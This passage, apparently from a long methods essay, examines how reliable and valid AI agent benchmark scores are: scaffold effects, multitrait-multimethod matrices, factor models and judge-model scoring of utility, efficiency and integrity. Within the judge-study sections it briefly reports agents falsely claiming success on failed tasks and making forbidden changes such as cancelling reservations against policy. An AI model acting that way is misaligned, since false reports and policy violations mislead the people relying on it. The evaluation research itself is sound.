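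Hardy and colleagues also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, the correlation to expect between models' results on the same tasks in two different scaffolds. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (interval 0.631 to 0.947), and both intervals are wide.

The figures for models are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and on some benchmarks few models ran in more than one. Only one of the 13 models on USACO ran in both scaffolds, and only two of the 24 on SWE-bench Verified Mini did. The estimates for these benchmarks therefore depend heavily on statistical assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one of the airline scaffolds from their own analysis because leaked data had invalidated its results, but Hardy and colleagues list it among their three. Part of the scaffold effect on the airline benchmark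 may therefore come from the leak.

Low reliability also doesn't mean that a benchmark is badly made, since, as Hardy and colleagues point out, current frontier models are often similar.

A very small direct comparison of scaffolds gives similar results. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models attempted 15 of tau-bench's retail tasks once in each of four scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Sonnet in another, and finished last in a third. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of this variation.

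Safety scores may be even harder to generalise from, which matters because integrity overlaps with safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks in four scaffolds and reports a reliability of 0.25, treating both benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up about 59% of the random variance, so a model that did well on one safety benchmark often did relatively badly on another. But five models are too few to show how reliable the scores are. The 95% interval for reliability runs from 0 to 0.88, and removing the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raises the estimate to 0.58. If integrity scores are as noisy as the first estimate suggests, their raw correlations with success will be low even if the two traits are closely related.

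Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues estimate that absolute reliability is near zero for claims about models on several of these benchmarks. They conclude that the dataset cannot support claims such as "this model's success rate exceeds 70%" beyond the conditions tested.

### Pooling benchmarks

For ranking models on varied agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. In the pooled estimates, the variance of model effects shared by all benchmarks is about 0.61. Another 0.27 is specific to a model on one benchmark, 0.13 to a model in one scaffold, and 0.30 to a particular combination of model, benchmark and scaffold. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a single benchmark is the shared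 variance divided by the total, 0.61 / 1.31, or about 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to about 0.76.

After removing the noise from tasks and scaffolds, the shared component (0.61) and the benchmark-specific component (0.27) imply a Pearson correlation between any two benchmarks of 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27), or about 0.69. The raw Kendall correlations between pairs of benchmarks range from −0.40 to 0.59, which could make the benchmarks seem to measure several unrelated abilities. Even with the shared component held at 0.61, the 95% interval for the benchmark-specific component allows a Pearson correlation anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost a single ability or with several moderately related ones.

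Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates of the shared model effect with four outside benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, τ²-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (tool use). When testing against SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench, they excluded the related benchmark from their own data. The estimated effect had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. It matched the outside ranking better than the simple average did on all four benchmarks, but three comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was statistically conclusive on its own.

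Hardy and colleagues call this evidence of prediction, "not proof of a universal one-dimensional agent capability". They note that the order of many neighbouring models in the estimated ranking is close to a coin toss, and that reliable scores may still fail to measure the intended ability. Their statistical model has only one shared dimension and treats everything else as specific to a benchmark or scaffold, so it would not identify coding and customer service as separate abilities even if they were.

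All nine benchmarks score task success, so even perfect agreement between them would not show whether efficiency and integrity are separate traits. High reliability would not show this either, because an average of unrelated traits can be reliable. If success and compliance were completely unrelated, but their scores had equal variance, independent errors and a reliability of 0.90 each, an equally weighted average of the two would also have a reliability of 0.90.

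## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

To find out whether its scores reflect separate traits, the furniture retailer has to examine how they correlate with each other. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed scoring several traits by several methods and correlating every score with every other. With only one method, a high correlation between two traits could mean that the traits are closely related or that the judge is marking both on the same general impression.

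Psychologists call the second possibility a halo effect. E. L. Thorndike suspected one in 1920 because ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed too high to be real. A later study, which Campbell and Fiske rearranged as a matrix, compared schoolchildren's ratings of each other with a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with the test's measure of honesty.

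### Four kinds of correlation

A full matrix requires every method to score every trait. It then contains four kinds of correlation.

| Kind | Name in the literature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Reliability | A judge's integrity scores on two sets of tasks |
| Same trait, different methods | Monotrait-heteromethod, or validity | Integrity scored by a judge and by a program |
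| Different traits, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | A judge's scores for integrity and utility |
| Different traits, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Integrity scored by a judge and utility by a program |

The retailer's plan does not produce a full matrix, because it applies the database check only to utility and the judge model only to integrity. Campbell and Fiske warn that such a design can mislead. If a researcher measures two traits by questionnaire and a third by observing behaviour, the first two may correlate more strongly with each other than with the third only because they share a method.

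Suppose the retailer instead applies two methods to all three traits. A program reads the trace, the log of the agent's actions. It scores utility with a database check, efficiency by counting tokens, and integrity by searching for forbidden actions and for prices that differ from what the tools returned. A judge model reads the same material, without the token count, and rates the agent on the same three traits. Higher scores are always better. The correlations below are invented, and for now we assume they come from thousands of agents, so we can ignore chance.

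| | Utility, program | Efficiency, program | Integrity, program | Utility, judge | Efficiency, judge | Integrity, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, program | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Efficiency, program | 0.10 | (0.95) | | | | |
| Integrity, program | 0.25 | 0.05 | (0.80) | | | |
| Utility, judge | **0.75** | 0.15 | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Efficiency, judge | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
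| Integrity, judge | 0.55 | 0.10 | **0.35** | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.85) |

Reliabilities are in brackets, and the correlations between two methods of scoring the same trait are in bold. Campbell and Fiske compare each bold figure with the other correlations that involve either of its two scores.

| Criterion | Utility | Efficiency | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two methods agree substantially | 0.75, met | 0.80, met | 0.35, weak |
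| They agree more than different traits scored by different methods | Highest rival 0.55, met | Highest rival 0.15, met | Highest rival 0.55, failed |
| They agree more than different traits scored by the same method | Highest rival 0.70, just met | Highest rival 0.20, met | Highest rival 0.70, failed |

Efficiency passes easily because the program and the judge largely agree on which agents are efficient, and neither set of efficiency scores correlates much with utility or integrity. This distinguishes efficiency only from the other two traits in the matrix. Efficiency might still be the same thing as brevity, for example, and the retailer would have to add a measure of brevity to find out.

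A fourth criterion is that the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method scores them. The example meets it, since utility and integrity are always the most closely related pair. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that the average correlation between different traits should also be similar for each method. Here it is 0.13 for the program and 0.35 for the judge, which suggests that something besides the traits raises the correlations between the judge's scores.

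Noise does not explain why integrity fails. If each score comes from its own set of tasks, Spearman's correction for noise raises the agreement between the two integrity scores from 0.35 to 0.42, but it also raises the correlation between judged integrity and the program's utility score from 0.55 to 0.63, which is still higher.

### Whether the judge is scoring an overall impression

Campbell and Fiske detect a method effect by checking whether two traits correlate more strongly when one method scores both than when different methods score them. Utility and integrity correlate at 0.70 when the judge scores both, but at 0.55 or 0.30 when the judge scores one and the program the other. When the program scores both, the correlation is 0.25, so the method effect comes from the judge.

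A shared method cannot explain the correlation of 0.55, because the program scored utility and the judge scored integrity. The judge's integrity scores follow actual task completion more closely than they follow the rule violations in the trace. These scores may reflect how well each conversation went overall, so that a satisfied customer at the end raises the integrity score as well. If we hold both utility scores constant, the correlation between the two integrity scores falls from 0.35 to 0.20, so they share little that is specific to integrity.

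But the program could also be wrong, because it cannot detect a policy that the agent made up in conversation. If more capable agents make up fewer policies, the judge's higher integrity scores for them would be justified. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske advise considering whether neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is really several things. The program might mostly catch forbidden refunds while the judge mostly catches false statements. The retailer treats integrity as a record of violations, so in that case each method would miss part of the record.

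The retailer could help settle this with an experiment that keeps the conduct in a set of conversations the same and changes only whether the task is completed. If the judge gives lower integrity scores when the task fails, those scores partly reflect utility. A third method would also help, such as human annotators working from a list of violations.

Human raters also show halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve judge models on student essays. The judges' scores for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to do well on several traits, so these correlations alone are not evidence of halo. On a residual measure meant to exclude that overlap, halo averaged 0.26. On two sets of essays where judges and humans used the same scoring scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

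The retailer already plans to have separate teams of people score utility and integrity, which removes one source of halo. For judge models, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to ask for a verdict on one criterion at a time. This would stop one verdict from directly influencing the next, but the judge would still see whether the task succeeded.

### Trait factors and method factors

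Psychologists later turned the matrix into a statistical model, using confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst specifies in advance which hidden factors influence which scores, then estimates the strength of each influence from the correlations. In the most general version, each score combines a trait, a method and noise:

score = a × trait + b × method + noise.

The loadings a and b can differ from score to score. Traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods, but the model assumes that no trait correlates with any method.

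For example, suppose judged utility has a loading of 0.7 on utility and 0.6 on the judge. Judged integrity has a loading of 0.4 on integrity and 0.8 on the judge, and the two traits correlate at 0.40. The expected correlation between the judged scores is then

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.11 + 0.48 = 0.59.

The analyst has to estimate the loadings from the correlations, and there may be no unique solution. For example, three traits and two methods give 15 correlations and six variances, or 21 known quantities, but the model has 22 unknowns: twelve loadings, six noise variances, three correlations between traits and one between methods.

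A third method gives 45 known quantities for 33 unknowns, but the model still has no unique solution if all the scores that share a factor have the same loading on it, as Eid points out in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*. The software may fail to settle on an answer, or return an impossible one, with a negative amount of noise or a correlation above 1.

In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted the general model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. It gave proper solutions for only 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. Small matrices based on small samples did worst, but even the smallest samples had 125 boys or 160 simulated cases, far more than the number of agents on most leaderboards.

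A simpler model drops the method factors and lets the noise in scores from the same method correlate. With it, Marsh and Bailey obtained proper solutions for 99% and 96% of the same matrices. However, Eid notes that the model mixes method effects with random error, which can make scores look less reliable than they are. With three traits and two methods, it also has 21 unknowns for 21 known quantities, so the analyst can't test its fit.

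Eid proposes the correlated-trait, correlated-method-minus-one model, in which one method is the reference and has no method factor. If the retailer chooses the program as the reference, each trait is whatever the program measures, apart from noise. The judge factor is the part of the judge's scores that the program's score for the same trait cannot predict. The model has only 18 unknowns.

This approach gives a simple measure of agreement. The share of the noise-free variation in judged integrity that the program's integrity score predicts is

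0.35² / (0.80 × 0.85) = 0.18.

The same calculation gives 0.71 for utility and 0.75 for efficiency. The retailer can do it with only the correlations and reliabilities, without fitting the full model.

The full model makes the stronger assumption that the judge factor is unrelated to any of the three traits as the program measures them. This assumption fails if the judge gives higher integrity marks to agents that complete their tasks. With the program's reliability for integrity set at 0.80, the model implies that judged integrity and the program's utility score correlate at 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.80, or about 0.11, but the correlation in the matrix is 0.55.

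If the analyst lets the software estimate the reliabilities, the model can reproduce every correlation in the matrix to within 0.03, but the estimated reliability of the program's integrity score is then only 0.16. This makes the judge look like a good measure of integrity and the program look like a source of noise. Repeated measurement has shown that the program's scores are reliable, so they cannot be mostly noise, although they may consistently measure something narrower than integrity. The retailer therefore cannot use good fit to decide which method to trust.

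Eid proves that with three traits and two methods, the model has a unique solution if all the traits correlate with each other. But when some correlations are close to zero, as they are for efficiency, small errors can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative variance. One way to find the loading of judged efficiency is to divide its correlation with the program's utility score by the correlation between the program's efficiency and utility scores, which gives 0.10 / 0.10 = 1. If chance lowered the first correlation to 0.05, the loading would be 0.5. To keep the agreement between the two efficiency scores at 0.80, the efficiency trait would then need a variance of 0.80 / 0.5 = 1.6. The program's efficiency score has a total variance of only 1, so its noise variance would have to be −0.6.

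The choice of reference method also matters. When Eid reanalysed ratings of 80 managers by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates, the fit changed with the reference method. For the retailer, choosing the program as the reference means treating the program's limited list of violations as the standard for integrity.

Marsh and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which of these models to use. They suggest measuring each combination of trait and method with several separate indicators, estimating the correlations without noise, and applying formal tests to Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They tried this on 18,047 pupils, using school subjects in place of methods. Measures of the same trait in different subjects, such as confidence in mathematics and in physics, correlated at 0.43 on average. That average was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects,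 but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject.

### Too few agents

Real leaderboards seldom have enough agents for such fine comparisons. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for four correlations from the example.

| Observed correlation | 10 agents | 20 agents | 30 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
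| 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| 0.55 | −0.12 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.80 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 0.35 | −0.36 to 0.80 | −0.11 to 0.69 | −0.01 to 0.63 | 0.16 to 0.51 |

With ten agents, a correlation of 0.35 between the two integrity scores would be compatible with no relationship or a very strong one. But the criteria depend on differences between correlations, and overlapping intervals do not settle whether two correlations really differ. A standard large-sample formula gives the number of agents needed for the 95% interval around each difference to exclude zero, assuming the sample showed exactly the correlations in the matrix.

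| Comparison | Difference | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judged efficiency with the program's efficiency score (0.80), or with judged utility (0.20) | 0.60 | About 11 |
| Judged integrity with judged utility (0.70), or with the program's integrity score (0.35) | 0.35 | About 28 |
| Judged integrity with the program's utility score (0.55), or with its integrity score (0.35) | 0.20 | About 100 |
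| Judged utility with the program's utility score (0.75), or with judged integrity (0.70) | 0.05 | About 500 |

With thirty models, the retailer could therefore show that efficiency is distinct from the other traits, and could just barely show that judged integrity correlates more strongly with judged utility than with the program's integrity score. It could not show that utility meets all the criteria. Small samples are common in this field. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) calculated its matrix from 25 models. Campbell and Fiske considered sampling error appreciable even in their main example, which had 124 people.

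These numbers are valid only if the agents are independent, but agents built on related models tend to have similar scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by resampling whole model families when they calculate intervals. The correlations also depend on which agents are included. A table restricted to the most successful agents has little variation in utility, which lowers the correlations that involve utility but may not change those for efficiency.

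Many leaderboards also have gaps. If only one method scores integrity, nobody can check its scores against another method's. If some agents lack some scores, an analyst may calculate each correlation from whichever agents have both, and those correlations can be mutually inconsistent. For example, if A correlates at 0.90 with both B and C in a complete table, B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, but when each correlation comes from different agents, the table might show 0.20. Marsh and Bailey list this treatment of missing data among the likely causes of improper solutions.

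### A geometric version of the matrix

In May 2026, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, proposed a geometric version of the matrix for language models. They represent each answer as a point in a space, such as a political map with an economic and a social axis. They then define nine metrics, most of them based on distances between points. For example, the Paraphrase Instability Score is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre when the same question appears in V different wordings:

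PIS = (1/V) Σ √((xᵥ − x̄)² + (yᵥ − ȳ)²).

Sakhawat and colleagues assign eight of the metrics to three dimensions, which they call instability, position and coverage, and use the ninth to check the judge. They describe the dimensions as orthogonal (independent of each other), but they only derive the formulas and do not run the nine metrics on a set of models or calculate the correlations between them. The cells of their matrix contain the names of metrics instead of the correlations found in Campbell and Fiske's.

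Some of the formulas make agreement within a dimension harder to achieve. The Linguistic Divergence Score, another measure of instability, is the average distance between a model's answers in different languages divided by its Paraphrase Instability Score. If the distance stays at 2 while the paraphrase score rises from 0.5 to 1, the divergence score falls from 4 to 2. The model then looks more stable by the divergence score even though it has become less stable by the paraphrase score.

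The claim of independence is also hard to test. Sakhawat and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.41 between political slant, which is a matter of position, and coverage of opposing views. They accept that independent traits may be correlated in particular groups of models, but they do not say what result would count against independence.

The framework would be of little use to most agent leaderboards even if its dimensions were valid. It does not measure task cost, and Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic, formal logic and executable code because changing a single character can reverse the result. One wrong digit in a refund can likewise make an agent fail a database check.

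## What comparisons across traits and scoring methods have found

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a comparison of this kind based on real scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as refusing harmful requests. In every task, the model answered a single prompt without using tools or talking to a customer. None of the benchmarks measured cost. The study can show whether labels such as "reasoning" and "bias" pick out separate traits in models, but any conclusion about agents is an inference because the tasks did not test them.

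Benchmark builders describe their aims in different words, so Desai and colleagues first had to decide which benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. They took a short phrase from the paper introducing each benchmark. Where a benchmark already had a category in HELM, an earlier large-scale benchmark study, they used that category, and otherwise they grouped similar phrases. For example, they put the phrases "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety dataset", from two different papers, under safety detection. This produced four capability concepts and seven safety concepts. The labels are broad, so two sound benchmarks with the same label may disagree because they define the concept differently.

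The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, apparently because the scores depended on the format of the answer. One of these, bAbI, included an instruction to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

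### Capability and safety concepts

Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated well, averaging 0.29 higher than safety benchmarks with the same label. But excluding summarisation, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated equally well, so two reasoning benchmarks ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the capability benchmarks have convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

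Many safety benchmarks failed the first of these tests. Correlations between benchmarks of refusal, safety detection or bias were often around zero or negative. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability than with other safety concepts, with an average difference of 0.04 in absolute correlation.

Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated negatively with capability. This can happen when knowledge lowers a model's score. WMDP, one of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, tests knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Desai and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A model can therefore look safe on WMDP either because it knows little or because it declines to answer.

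Eight of the nine main results held both for the 27 models released before October 2024 and for the 26 released later. The ninth had the same direction in both groups but was less certain.

### One shared trait or two

Desai and colleagues also ran a test on individual answers, using the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate people's traits to their answers. The chance that model m answers question i correctly is

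P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ)),

where θₘ is the model's level on the trait and bᵢ is the difficulty of the question. A model one unit above the difficulty of a question answers it correctly 73% of the time.

For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each model a single θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. If a model is strong on one benchmark and weak on the other, a single θ falls in between and predicts both badly. They scored each version's predictions of the hidden answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much the second trait added to the AUC.

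| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Any two with the same capability label | 0.012 |
| Any two with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separate traits for reasoning and knowledge add less than separate traits for two reasoning benchmarks, so these answers give no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as different abilities. The study's narrow 95% interval for that pair (0.010 to 0.011) comes from resampling questions, so it does not show how much the result would vary with other models.

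Refusal and over-refusal separate most clearly. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for declining harmless ones. The two correlate at −0.42 when high scores are good on both, so models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. They may partly measure the same trait, caution, in opposite directions. The single-θ version cannot represent this, because a higher θ raises the predicted score on both benchmarks. When comparing privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores with capability, Desai and colleagues reversed them to avoid the same problem. Unless one of the two refusal scores is also reversed, part of the 0.062 comes from their opposite signs.

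Agents could show the same pattern. If the integrity tasks mostly reward refusing and the utility tasks mostly reward acting, a general tendency to act would raise utility scores and lower integrity scores.

### A bias benchmark that follows reasoning

A benchmark can also measure something different from its label. BBQ tests for social bias by asking questions about ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

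Rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23), which suggests that BBQ needs a new label. This matters in practice because BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in Anthropic's February 2026 release of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same test gave no reason to relabel OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. OR-Bench correlated more strongly with its own group than with any of three capability groups, by at least 0.52.

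A compliance test for agents could likewise measure reasoning, if the hardest part is working out what a long policy requires.

### Whether the scoring format matters more than the concept

Several bias benchmarks score race and gender separately. Desai and colleagues compared the correlation between race and gender scores on the same benchmark with the correlation between scores for the same trait, such as gender bias, on two different benchmarks. The correlation within a benchmark was higher by 0.72 on average. Each benchmark's design, including its questions and scoring, seems to affect scores more than the group it asks about. Race and gender bias may be aspects of one trait, which would explain why their scores agree within a benchmark but not why two measures of gender bias disagree.

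They also ran a regression on pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. It predicted how strongly each pair's rankings correlated, based on whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, written answers that had to match a reference, and written answers marked by a judge model.

| How the regression coded format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
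|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge model or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Shared format predicted similarity better than shared concept did, especially when formats were distinguished only by whether a judge marked the answers. However, the second row is weaker evidence of a judge effect than it appears, because all the judge-scored benchmarks in the regression measure refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, is scored without a judge. The regression can therefore barely separate the effect of using a judge from that of testing refusal. The two-way coding also counts reasoning and comprehension benchmarks as sharing a format, and these would probably correlate well in any format.

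Model rankings on the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench resemble those on other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those on the judge-scored refusal benchmarks, and they correlate at about 0.5 with those on two reasoning benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the scoring method affects rankings, since the difference could also come from the task: choosing between two options is not the same as declining a request.

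Desai and colleagues rescored several refusal and over-refusal benchmarks with a second judge model, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, but it could still come from either the use of a judge or refusal itself. Separating the two would require scoring refusal without a judge and reasoning with one, as in Campbell and Fiske's full matrix.

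### Four ways of scoring the same conversations

With agents, several methods can score the same conversation, so differences between tasks don't affect the comparison. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

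Four evaluators scored every episode. The first, which Im calls native scoring, is the benchmark's own check of the final database and the required actions. The second is a judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, that reads the conversation and the log of tool calls. The third is a version of that judge that also gets the company's policy. The fourth is a simple rule that only checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise.

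When the judge scored an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The counts below are calculated from Im's figures.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Native scoring failed | 929 | 78 |

The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is only 0.15. The judge passed almost 96% of all episodes, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree about 90% of the time. Its high agreement with itself is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

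Im concludes that the evaluators measure different properties. A simpler explanation, that the judge passes nearly everything, also fits these numbers. To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They asked whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

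| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Judge | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| Judge with policy | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| Simple rule | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 |
| Always answering yes | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 |

The judge's row is close to the last one. The judge agrees with people somewhat more often about policy than about the task, but a judge that passed every episode would too, because most episodes complied with the policy. The table therefore gives no evidence that this judge was measuring compliance while native scoring was measuring success.

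No evaluator did better on the policy question than always answering yes. The two annotators also found policy the hardest question. Even after they met to agree on a criterion and relabelled the episodes, their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 for policy, compared with 0.69 for the task question. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. If two people reading the same policy often disagree, it will be hard to find two methods that agree on integrity.

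The judge's leniency matters most for serious errors. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a change that it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the policy. The judge passed all 11, except when it read the full transcript without the policy, when it passed 10. The simple rule necessarily caught all 11, because Im's definition of these cases includes an unexpected change to the database. A fairer comparison covers all 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. Native scoring failed 40 of them, the simple rule 24, and the judge between 6 and 9, depending on what it read.

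One reason may be that judges rely on what the agent says about its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares failed τ²-Bench episodes in which the agent claimed success with failed episodes in which it admitted failure. The judges rated the admitted failures as more likely to be failures. When the most explicit admissions were excluded, the judges still rated the false claim of success as the more likely failure in only 14% to 32% of pairs. Giving one judge the full task specification did not help it identify failed episodes, and its AUC went from 0.640 to 0.632.

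This method effect could make judged utility and honesty seem to conflict even if real success and honesty were unrelated. If the judge scores utility, an agent that falsely reports success will look more capable than an equally capable agent that tells the truth. But closing messages cannot fully explain the judges' poor performance, because the same judges also did badly on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents signal completion without writing a closing message.

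### When scoring errors change a ranking

Im's study compares verdicts on episodes and includes only two models, so it cannot show much about rankings. A lenient judge doesn't necessarily change them. Suppose an agent's true success rate is s, and the judge passes a share f of its failures and fails a share m of its successes. The measured success rate is then

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f = f + (1 − m − f)s.

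If f and m are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the measured rates keep the agents in the right order and correlate perfectly with the true rates. Apart from sampling noise, errors change the order only when they affect some agents more than others.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) provides data for checking this. It contains 1,302 runs by four agents that use websites. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. The table compares three ways of measuring success on WebArena, one of the study's five benchmarks.

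| Model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen, but the judge and the rules both put Qwen ahead. The percentages imply 78 tasks for each agent. The experts counted 33 successes for GPT-4o and 26 for Qwen. Under the rules, the counts were 20 and 23, a net loss of 13 for GPT-4o and three for Qwen. Lù and colleagues explain that WebArena's rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording. One task requires exactly "Acadia National Park", so an agent that finds the right answer but gives it in a full sentence fails.

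The judge made the opposite kind of error, adding six successes for GPT-4o and 15 for Qwen. In one example, a judge accepted Qwen's claim to have opened the item in the second row of a page, although it had chosen one in the first. Two automatic methods can therefore produce the same ranking even when experts reject it. But Qwen leads by only two tasks with the judge and three with the rules, so chance could have produced either reversal.

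The choice of labels can also change which agent comes first. Huang reanalysed all 1,302 runs and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first under the experts' labels, with 33.9% against 32.8% for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o came first under labels from a GPT-4o mini judge. The judge and the benchmarks' own rules each reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

Claude's lead is about four tasks out of 351. According to Huang, the judge wrongly passed 18% of failures and overestimated the average success rate by 7.9 points. Together with the experts' average of 27.8%, these figures imply that it also wrongly failed about 18% of successes. If these rates were the same for both agents, the formula above would reduce Claude's lead from 1.1 points to 0.7. GPT-4o would then move ahead if the share of failures wrongly passed rose by just over one point for it alone. The reversal shows that a narrow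 lead is fragile, and it is weak evidence that the judge strongly favours either agent.

On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge overrated Qwen by 19 points and GPT-4o by only eight, so these results do not show a simple preference for OpenAI's own agent.

Huang also used the expert labels to correct the automatic ones. The corrected averages were 27.9% for the benchmarks' rules and 27.8% for the judge, compared with the experts' 27.8%. Correction also reduced the prediction error for agents left out of the fitting. But a correction that uses only the pass-or-fail verdict and treats all agents alike cannot undo a reversal in the agents' order on a single benchmark, because it raises or lowers the scores without changing their order.

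Judges did much worse on side effects, which are closer to integrity, than on task success. When a GPT-4o mini judge marked a run as successful, the experts agreed in 61% to 65% of cases, depending on the judge's input. When it reported a side effect, they agreed in about 7%. Part of the difference arises because side effects are rare, so even a fairly good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Still, a leaderboard that used these reports as an integrity score would mostly count false alarms.

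### Whether a better judge removes the problem

Most of these judges are old or small models, so a better judge might make the method effects disappear. There is good evidence for this on task success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. It wrongly passes between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges.

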